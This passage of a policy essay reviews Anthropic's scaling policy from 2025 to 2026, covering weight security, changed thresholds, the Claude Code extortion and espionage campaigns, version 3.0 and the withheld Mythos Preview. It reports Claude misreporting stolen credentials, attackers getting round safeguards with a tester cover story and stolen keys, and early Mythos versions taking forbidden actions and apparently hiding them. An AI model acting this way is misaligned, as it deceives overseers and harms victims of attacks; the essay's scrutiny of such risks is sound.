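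Six months later, a second argument began over whether Anthropic met even the narrower standard. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, and that Microsoft had just been added. In its policy, Anthropic promises protection against "corporate espionage teams". If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take Claude's weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, which are very hard to protect from someone who can open them up.

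Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said that the May revision had put this scenario out of scope, because insiders could include people at partner companies with authorised access. Habryka found this reading strained, since he and the people he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected.

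Karnofsky then said that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights. The policy refers instead to access to systems that process the weights, a much larger category. He had asked around and was still not sure why. On his reading, a data-centre technician with no authorisation is still an attacker Anthropic must stop. He doubted that such a person could easily get the weights out, but was not personally confident of it.

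Habryka did not prove a breach, since he was guessing about how the data centres work and Anthropic said it could not discuss its partners. He put the chance that any of the three companies would think a theft worth attempting within a year at about 6 per cent, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He was concerned about whether the policy meant anything. The exchange partly supports that concern, because a senior employee defending the policy could not explain the wording that determines whom it excludes. Karnofsky promised to push for a clearer version and concluded that the policy had probably been too detailed to begin with.

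### The thresholds that moved

Critics on the same forum also complained that Anthropic had moved its AI research threshold upwards. The history is easier to follow in a table:

| Ability | First version (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 2.1 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signs of autonomy, such as software tasks of two to eight hours | ASL-3 | More testing and faster preparation | Unchanged |
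| All the work of an entry-level researcher | No separate threshold | At least ASL-3 weight security | ASL-3 weight security |
| Dramatically faster AI progress | No separate threshold | At least ASL-3 weight security | At least ASL-4 weight security |

Version 2.1 caused much of the confusion by splitting one threshold into two and naming them "AI R&D-4" and "AI R&D-5", although the first requires only ASL-3 security. The requirement for replacing an entry-level researcher stayed much the same, and the requirement for dramatic acceleration became stricter, but some readers mistakenly concluded that Anthropic had moved the old threshold up a level.

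Anthropic had made the more important change in October 2024, when it turned the lowest of these abilities from a trigger into a checkpoint. It said it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and had since decided that such abilities did not require ASL-3. One critic wished Anthropic had kept the trigger, because models seemed about to reach it in 2025 and the company would then have had to practise meeting its own rules before it faced a model that could replace its researchers.

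Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 partly answers this complaint, because the weapons threshold gave the company practice with ASL-3 anyway. But since ASL-3 is already in place, a model able to replace an entry-level researcher would trigger no new security. Anthropic would only have to write a detailed argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It voluntarily practised this with Opus 4, which had not crossed the threshold, in a pilot report on sabotage risk finished in October (Anthropic, 2025). It also published reviews of the report by an internal team and by METR, and later promised similar reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

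Version 2.1 also dropped the 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including early-warning tests for it, before training an ASL-3 model. Lovely pointed out that when Opus 4 came out, the policy still did not specify ASL-4 protections. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that the current policy defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. It did, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for them. But early release is supposed to give a company time to prepare for the next level, and a company cannot say how much time it needs if it does not know what that level will require.

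### If the company can redraw the level

The argument for early release depends on the promises that stronger rules will apply once models become more dangerous and that those rules will be worth waiting for. Anthropic can weaken the first promise by raising a threshold, as it did with autonomy in 2024, which lets it release features under lighter rules for longer. It can weaken the second by reducing what the higher level requires, as it did with insiders in 2025. With Opus 4, it went further than the first promise required by applying ASL-3 before establishing that the model needed it.

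Such changes can reasonably be defended. Anthropic wrote its first standards before any model needed them, and a rule that nobody could correct would force the company to spend money on protections that did little good. Anthropic also has a procedure for changes, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Before the new text takes effect, Anthropic publishes it with a record of the differences. Greenblatt credited Anthropic with making its changes easy to see.

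When a company publishes a rule change, outsiders can see that the rule has changed but not why. A company would publish a narrower rule shortly before a launch whether it had learned that a protection was unnecessary or had run out of time. Running out of time is a greater worry for weight security than for other protections, because a company cannot count on learning about weight security from its customers. If its security staff fall behind, the easiest fix is to edit the standard.

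A company that releases a feature because its models need only the lower level could remove much of this doubt by committing to the higher level as defined on the release date. It could still revise the policy, but it would have to report whether it had also met the earlier version. For computer use, Anthropic would have had to judge Opus 4 by the rules of October 2024, which required its security to withstand a dishonest employee with access to the weights, unless that employee was a highly sophisticated agent of a foreign state.

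## Coding agents used for extortion and espionage in 2025

The argument for early release depends on the assumption that a feature can do only limited harm while its model needs no more than ASL-2 safeguards. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, was a harder test of that assumption than computer use. Within nine months of its release, Anthropic reported that a criminal and a group of state-backed hackers had each used it to break into organisations and steal their data.

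### Claude Code and the missing cyber threshold

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A programmer types a request into a terminal, and the tool reads and edits files, runs tests and issues commands. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* called the tool a "limited research preview" and said that in early tests it had completed, in one pass, tasks that would take a person at least 45 minutes. Anthropic wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding so that it could improve later models. The announcement did not repeat the safety argument Anthropic had made four months earlier for releasing computer use.

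Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported improvement in every field tested, including cyberattacks, but the model stayed at ASL-2. Irregular, a security firm that designed the cyber tests and analysed the results, described the model as "responsibly secure".

Anthropic's scaling policy listed cyberattacks only for further investigation, so no cyber result could have triggered ASL-3 automatically. Anthropic defined the ability of concern as significantly enhancing or automating "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new software flaws or organising large intrusions that are hard to detect. It promised to consult experts and to consider releasing models with advanced cyber abilities in stages or to selected customers, but it allowed itself to test models after release. Anthropic kept the same entry in version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect in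 May 2025, before it discovered either campaign.

Anthropic treated hacking differently from biological and chemical weapons, partly because defenders might use the same hacking skills. It saw no clear reason to expect better defences to offset a model's help with those weapons.

### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and then threatened to publish it unless they paid. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code helped throughout, from finding vulnerable networks to working out how much each victim could afford. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

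The number of victims is less certain than the coverage suggested. The Japan Times (2025) wrote that the scheme had affected at least 17 organisations, but Anthropic wrote in its summary that the criminal had "targeted" at least 17, and in its full report that the campaign was "potentially affecting" that many. Anthropic confirmed thefts from several, including a defence contractor and a financial institution. The stolen data included social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by US arms-export rules. Anthropic did not name the victims or report whether anyone had paid.

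If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than one ten-thousandth of the damage that Anthropic's first scaling policy counts as a catastrophe. That total excludes the harm to patients whose medical records a criminal now holds, but even with that harm included, the campaign would fall far short of the policy's definition.

Anthropic did not disclose which model the criminal used. It could have been an ASL-2 model or an ASL-3 model such as Opus 4, which had been available since May. The case is therefore an imperfect test of ASL-2, but ASL-3 protections would probably have made little difference, because the misuse classifiers Anthropic added for ASL-3 covered only biological weapons.

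Anthropic also did not explain how it discovered the campaign. It banned the accounts involved, began building a classifier for this type of activity, developed another detection method and shared technical details with partners. OODA Loop quoted Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as telling The Verge that one person could now do what might previously have taken a team of skilled attackers.

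### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, some into major technology companies and government agencies. It also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams. If so, banning the group's accounts would not have ended the intrusions.

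Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. But Claude claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. In the extortion case, which Anthropic dated to June in this later account, a person had directed the work much more closely.

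The operators persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to be security professionals testing their clients' defences. The extortionist had told a similar story. This lie is difficult to guard against because genuine testers ask for much of the same work.

Anthropic again did not name a model or safety level. It reported that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

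### Doubts about Claude's contribution

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that the announcement caused both alarm and scepticism. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* described suspicions that Anthropic had played down the human role, perhaps to make its product look more capable.

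Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that defenders use to recognise an attacker, and said the attack techniques were standard ones that existing tools could detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports these exchanges, but misreports Anthropic as claiming that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

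Klein conceded to the sceptics that people had to build the software that coordinated Claude's work, which he called the hardest part of the system, and that they reviewed Claude's findings before it moved on to the next stage. He still thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

The critics mainly dispute how much Claude contributed, and give little reason to doubt that the intrusions happened. This matters for early release because if the hackers could have done the same with ordinary tools, Claude Code caused little of the harm. That is plausible for a government with trained staff. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have built its own system, and suggested that the group wanted to be noticed. The extortionist, who apparently worked alone, is less likely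 to have had other ways to do it.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has conflicting incentives. Reports of Claude's hacking skill make the model look powerful, but they also show that Anthropic's safeguards failed. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models that it detects, so the two cases don't reveal how common such attacks were.

### The case for giving defenders the same tools

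In its account of GTG-1002, Anthropic argued that it should keep developing and releasing models despite this kind of misuse, because the abilities that make Claude useful in attacks also make it crucial for defence. Security teams can use it to find weaknesses and to detect and respond to intrusions, and Anthropic's own investigators relied on it to analyse the large amounts of data from the campaign. If attackers will get similar tools elsewhere anyway, withholding Claude would mostly hurt defenders.

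This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but it doesn't by itself justify giving everyone the same access. Anthropic later set up a Cyber Verification Program, which offers qualifying security professionals advanced cyber abilities with fewer blocks, so it can treat defenders differently from other customers, at least to some extent. Anthropic's best reply is that much of what an attacker needs from Claude Code is ordinary programming, which it could not withhold from unverified customers without ruining the product. A small hospital or charity may also benefit from a general coding tool without applying to a programme for security specialists.

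Anthropic did not estimate how much defenders had gained. The example from its own investigation shows that Claude can help them, but not whether hospitals and government offices were adopting it as quickly as attackers were.

Anthropic also argues that studying the misuse it observes improves its detection. Both campaigns led to new safeguards, which supports the premise that real use reveals problems a developer might otherwise miss. General release has an advantage over restricted testing here, because invited testers can show that Claude is able to break into a network, but not which criminals will try it or how they will organise the work.

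These lessons came only after victims had been harmed, though, and their benefit is hard to measure. About three months after Anthropic identified the extortion campaign, GTG-1002 used a similar cover story and succeeded against several targets. Anthropic has not said whether the defences it developed after the first case helped it catch the second. It also has not published how long either group operated before detection, which would show whether its monitoring was getting faster.

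### The record in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September, covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that the way of working it had documented in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Software for running such attacks is now publicly available. Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, so they do not show how often Claude is misused, but the confirmed harm is much greater than in 2025:

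- A group that Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.
- Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole over a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another case, they took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.
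- A lone political activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month.

The last case closely resembles the ability that Anthropic began investigating in 2024. The activist's case also suggests that one reassurance from the computer use release, that novices would probably lack the knowledge for an extreme attack, was out of date. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

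Attackers had also found a way to weaken account bans, one of Anthropic's main responses. Several groups stole the access keys of legitimate Anthropic customers and ran attacks through those customers' accounts, in one case for about three weeks. Unlike stealing the weights, this leaves the model on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic can cancel a stolen key. But the attack looks at first like an honest customer's activity, and checks on who opens an account do not help. Restricted releases face the same problem. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it.

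The Associated Press report *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, published by WDBO, says Anthropic "blocked" attempts at cyberattacks and other misuse. But in many of the cases above, Anthropic intervened only after the attackers had taken the data.

All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra safeguards against it. Those safeguards may be effective, but customers had these models for only part of the period, and attackers already succeeding with Opus had less reason to try them.

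### What an ASL-2 rating covered

A cyber threshold might not have prevented the 2025 campaigns. OpenAI's framework had one at the time, but one based on Anthropic's description of worrying cyber abilities might not have stopped the release of Claude Code, because that description focuses on sophisticated and destructive attacks. The extortionist wanted money, and GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. Claude helped both mainly by doing familiar work faster and with fewer people. Anthropic now considers this a more pronounced danger than the mass production of new ways to exploit software flaws.

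Anthropic had hoped to publish updates on cyber risk about every six months. In a post about GTG-1002, it reported that its evaluations had shown models' cyber abilities doubling in six months, so a reassuring finding from a feature's release could soon be out of date.

The second premise of the early-release argument holds only in a narrow form. Nothing in these cases approached a catastrophe as Anthropic's policy defined it. But when Anthropic put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2, it certified only that the model lacked catastrophic abilities in weapons and AI research, the two fields with thresholds, and not that a coding agent built on the model could do no serious harm. To justify a general release on safety grounds, a developer has to estimate that harm separately, including harm to people who have never used its products, such as the patients whose records the extortionist took.

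## Anthropic in early 2026: a looser rule, then a model held back

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause when protections are not ready. This made it harder to tell when stronger security is required, and therefore whether a release comes before that point. Six weeks later, Anthropic held back a model that its policy allowed it to release. That decision tested restricted release, an option Anthropic had not discussed when it launched computer use.

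### The end of the general promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February without the commitment to pause that Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as part of the old policy. In the new policy, Anthropic reasoned that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

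The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks every leading developer should do:

| Ability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams cannot cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the model |
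| Helping expert teams to make new weapons of these kinds | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Working inside important organisations with enough access for serious sabotage | Regular reports on the model's abilities, its behaviour and Anthropic's monitoring | A strong argument that the model will not commit such sabotage |
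| Automating research in AI or other key fields | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests and outside review | Security near RAND's level 4, and protection even against insiders with the most access |

For two of these abilities, Anthropic recommends better protection of model weights than it promises to provide. Unlike ASL-3, RAND's level 4 is meant to stop leading states. The recommended protection against insiders covers even a company's chief executive. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped the requirement that its own security stop employees with access to the systems that process its weights.

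The policy now uses AI Safety Levels only as names for protections that already exist. For future models, it calls for a convincing argument instead of a list of controls, because Anthropic had found such lists too rigid.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic now has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals for its safety work. It grades its own progress and has promised to try not to weaken goals simply because it is failing to reach them.

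One goal was to build an internal system that could find as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic completed the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The goal had a clear test and Anthropic met it ahead of schedule, though the company both designed the test and judged the result.

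The second new document is a Risk Report, due every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. In it, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks and describe any gaps between its own protections and those it recommends to the industry. Outside review is required only once a model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, although Anthropic was already running trial reviews of less capable models.

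Outsiders can learn more from a Risk Report than from a safety level, because the report has to describe the overall danger and not just which side of a line a model is on. But it does not stop a release. In a second post on version 3.0, about its details, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the most important omission to be the lack of any condition that a model must meet before deployment.

### How competitors affect the decision

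In the 2024 policy, a careless competitor could justify an exception. Version 3.0 makes competitors part of the ordinary rule. An appendix describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a model that can automate or transform AI research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
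- **Every competitor with such a model is careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence of this, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better protection.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

The list omits a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in that situation, which may well be the usual one. The promises it does make may rarely apply, because a company seldom has clear evidence about models its rivals have not announced. Anthropic admitted that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

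These promises to delay also do not cover weapons. If a model could help experts develop a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research, Anthropic would apply its own planned protections and explain the remaining risk in a report, regardless of its position relative to its competitors.

### Kaplan's and Karnofsky's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the competitive reason most directly when he told TIME that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Futurism reports that he said in the same interview that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind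 had both recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulation.

Anthropic described the old policy as a partial success. It had pushed the company to build its ASL-3 classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies that the danger was real, which mostly did not happen. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

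Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. RAND considers its level 5 "currently not possible" and expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pressing for it for about a year. He put less weight on competition than Kaplan did, and more on the old policy's effects inside the company. In his view, a safety rule works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a target, and many teams with other priorities worked together to reach it. He did not think protecting the weights from state-backed thieves was achievable soon enough. Anthropic's leaders thought a model might need that protection within two years, and he saw no way to provide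 it in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing the company just as much in some other way.

Karnofsky said the old rule also made honest assessment harder. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause, at great harm to itself. He felt great pressure to conclude that models were still below the thresholds, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments. He also expected a pause by Anthropic alone to achieve little, because the evidence of danger would still be disputed. Anthropic would look alarmist, he thought, and its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

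The pressure that Karnofsky described is as good a reason to worry about the new rule as about the old one. It suggests that Anthropic's judgment about danger can be swayed when a particular answer would be burdensome. Version 3.0 reduces the pressure by making that answer less burdensome. Its reports may therefore be franker than the old assessments, but an admission that a model is dangerous will have fewer consequences.

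### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it did. He says people had relied on the old commitments, and abandoning them made it harder for other companies and governments to trust Anthropic, or to trust one another's promises. He accepts that the change might be right and praises Anthropic for announcing it openly, well before the rule forced a pause. But he thinks breaking the promise did harm even if Anthropic had a good reason.

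Oliver Habryka, who had earlier questioned whether Anthropic met its security standard, took a similar view. He called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it, so he supported abandoning it while holding Anthropic accountable for the broken promise. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he did not think the old policy was a good reason to do so. He thought a company that stopped because of a badly drafted promise would seem to have sabotaged itself.

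Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company had always been free to revise its policy and had mentioned competitors early on. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter examined an early explanation of if-then commitments, which promised to delay development or deployment "if needed". The text did not explicitly promise to pause alone, but the commenter found it odd to read the promise as depending on whether others also delayed, because the text set no such condition.

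The wording alone allows either reading. Karnofsky's account favours the critics, because he accepted that people had easily come to believe the promise was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The old exception for competitors was also much narrower than the new rule. It applied when someone else had already created the danger, or was about to, and Anthropic would add little to it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to build a dangerous model in a close race without breaking any promise to delay.

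### When the requirement becomes a judgment

Anthropic's case for releasing computer use in October 2024 relied on a fairly clear line between ASL-2 and the levels above it. Outsiders could disagree about where a model stood, but they knew that crossing the line would oblige the company to take difficult and expensive measures. Releasing a feature "early" therefore meant releasing it before the model crossed that line.

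Version 3.0 keeps ASL-3 protections for models that might help amateurs make weapons. Above ASL-3, Anthropic promises research, records and reports rather than a definite level of security, and it judges for itself whether its arguments are good enough. If it describes a new feature as released before higher security is required, outsiders cannot tell when the requirement will take effect, or whether it ever will.

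This complicates the condition for early release set out earlier. By giving up its promise to stop, Anthropic made it more likely that features will still have unfixed flaws when they reach dangerous models, at least for risks that the old policy covered. That makes learning early more valuable, but the company is now under less pressure to use what it learns. The rewrite changed little for prompt injection, which no version of the policy had covered.

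### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. Version 3.1, of 2 April, which Anthropic described as a clarification, made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is more strongly worded, stating that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in situations that the appendix does not cover. This at least partly addresses the close race with a careless competitor, but the company could still consider a pause and decide against it.

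Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This revision limited the company's discretion more than any other. A reviewer can publicly disagree with Anthropic's reasoning, but Anthropic can still go ahead.

On 26 May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under the February version, a model would have crossed it by significantly helping a moderately resourced team that included experts. Now a model has to replace the rare specialists, perhaps only hundreds worldwide, whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic said the new threshold matched the danger more closely. It also looks harder to reach, and Anthropic made the change shortly before releasing a much more capable model to the public. The timing recalls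 the exclusion of insiders a week before the release of Claude Opus 4, but this change mattered less because crossing the threshold would not have obliged Anthropic to stop.

Version 3.4, of 8 July, adjusted the AI research threshold again and made several changes to the Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, and the others receive a version with a few details removed. Anthropic made this change to limit access to very sensitive material as the company grew. It must also disclose in general terms when it removes something from the public version.

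### Claude Mythos Preview

On 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic began using an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview widely within the company. It had expected the model to be unusually capable, so for the first time it set aside 24 hours beforehand to check that the model would not damage the company's systems.

The model was exceptionally good at hacking. Without human help, it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to a few partners, for defensive security work.

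The UK AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, that would imply a success rate of about 96 per cent per step. At a 30 per cent success rate per attempt, an attacker who could make five attempts would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But with only ten attempts in the test, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulation also doesn't show how well the model would do against people defending a real network.

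In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz compares the decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019, which he counts as the only earlier case of a developer initially withholding a model from the public entirely. OpenAI was worried about harms it could not specify, whereas Anthropic withheld its model because anyone with a credit card could have used it to obtain working attacks on widely used software.

### Did the policy require Anthropic to hold it back?

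The policy did not require it. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic stated that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The assessment under the policy was fairly reassuring:

- For known chemical and biological weapons, the risk was very low but not negligible, given the existing safeguards.
- For new weapons of these kinds, the risk would stay low even after a general release, though Anthropic was very uncertain about this.
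- The risk from the model pursuing its own aims was very low, but higher than for earlier models.
- The model had not crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic held this conclusion with less confidence than for any previous model.

The list did not include hacking. Mowshowitz had already noticed that version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations, even though OpenAI and Google treated them as a core risk to test for. The old policy had no cyber threshold either, but it committed Anthropic to consider giving models with cyber capabilities to selected customers first. Anthropic removed that passage from its policy, then in April released such a model to selected customers first.

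In the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, one commenter objected to the charge that the policy had failed to control the release. The commenter suggested a more charitable reading, that Anthropic had found a specific danger and the policy was meant for more general ones. That describes the policy's purpose accurately, but a policy on catastrophic risk has an important gap if it has no rule for a model that can break into most of the world's software. Anthropic's good judgment made up for the gap in this case, but a company with less patience, or more pressure from investors, could have followed the same policy and released the model.

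People also disputed whether Anthropic had followed the new policy. The policy requires the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company did not do so when it should have. Whether that is right depends partly on when a model available only to partners counts as publicly deployed, which matters more as restricted releases become more common.

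### Risks that remained inside the company

Anthropic withheld the model from the public but reported that its own staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks in which it acted with some independence. A misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, could do damage in such work even if no customer used it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from its own use than from customers' use.

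Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but early versions occasionally took clearly forbidden actions and, in even rarer cases, seemed to hide what they had done. Late in its testing, Anthropic also discovered mistakes of its own that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring too much. It said some of these problems came to light after staff began using the model. A developer can therefore learn a good deal by using a model for real work internally before release, but it needs to contain the model well enough to keep any problems from causing serious harm.

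### Project Glasswing

Anthropic organised the partners into a consortium called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, its purpose was to strengthen existing software before such abilities became widespread. At that point, Anthropic had announced no plans to sell the model.

The idea depends on defenders needing more time than attackers. Both can use a model like Mythos to find a flaw, but attackers can exploit it at once, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. If everyone receives the model on the same day, attackers have the advantage. A restricted release gives defenders time to do this work first.

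Choosing large technology companies as partners makes sense because one repair to a popular product protects everyone who installs it. This approach does less for organisations that write their own software or rarely update it, including many hospitals and local governments. These organisations have no access to the model, and a published repair can show attackers where to look on systems that haven't been updated. Anthropic also has to decide which defenders to trust, giving a private company considerable influence over whose systems become safer first.

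The head start lasts only until a competitor releases a similar model or someone steals the weights. Project Glasswing therefore needed weight security more than an ordinary release would have. If the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous to sell, that ability also made it a valuable target for theft, and ASL-3 security is not designed to stop the most capable states.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

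In June, about two months after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was a Mythos-class model with the same general level of ability as the one Anthropic had held back, but with added safeguards meant to block the most dangerous uses, including malicious hacking.

Fable 5 then went out of service for about 18 days. Customers could therefore lose access to a leading model at short notice, even though some had presumably begun to build on it. This weakens the objection to early release that a widely used system is practically impossible to withdraw. But a withdrawal of under three weeks is much easier to accept than a permanent one, and it cannot undo attacks that have already happened.

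None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September threat report involved Fable or Mythos. That is an encouraging first sign for the safeguards, but the evidence covers only a few months.

### Could restricted release replace general release?

Early general release was supposed to ensure that solutions were ready by the time stronger models arrived. In April 2026, after more than a year of public use of Claude Code, Anthropic still did not consider its safeguards against misuse for hacking good enough for Mythos. As with prompt injection, public use had helped Anthropic start on solutions earlier, but not all of them were ready in time.

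Restricted release and internal use then brought several benefits that the argument attributes to general release. They exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's own testing and gave it two months to prepare safeguards for a public model. They also gave software makers a chance to repair flaws before criminals could look for them with the same tool, which a general release cannot do. Anthropic's automated testing has also improved. If its own system can now find more serious jailbreaks than hundreds of paid outsiders, Anthropic has less need of the public to find them.

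Supporters of early release can reasonably reply that Anthropic knew what to guard against partly because it had seen how criminals and spies used Claude Code. Glasswing's partners were honest, so working with them could not have shown Anthropic an attacker posing as a security tester or using a stolen customer account. On this view, the restricted release of 2026 worked as well as it did because of the earlier general releases. Anthropic had lessons from both those releases and Glasswing when it designed the safeguards for Fable 5, so the two months of Glasswing cannot settle how much the earlier lessons contributed.

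Waiting also has a downside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later claimed that it had reduced the company's lead. If so, by Anthropic's own reasoning the delay hurt safety as well as profit, because version 3.0 promises the most caution when the company is clearly ahead. But that loss must be weighed against the harm from giving every attacker the model in April, which would have fallen mostly on people outside Anthropic. The company voluntarily accepted the loss in April and did so again in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

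## OpenAI's releases at its High and Critical levels

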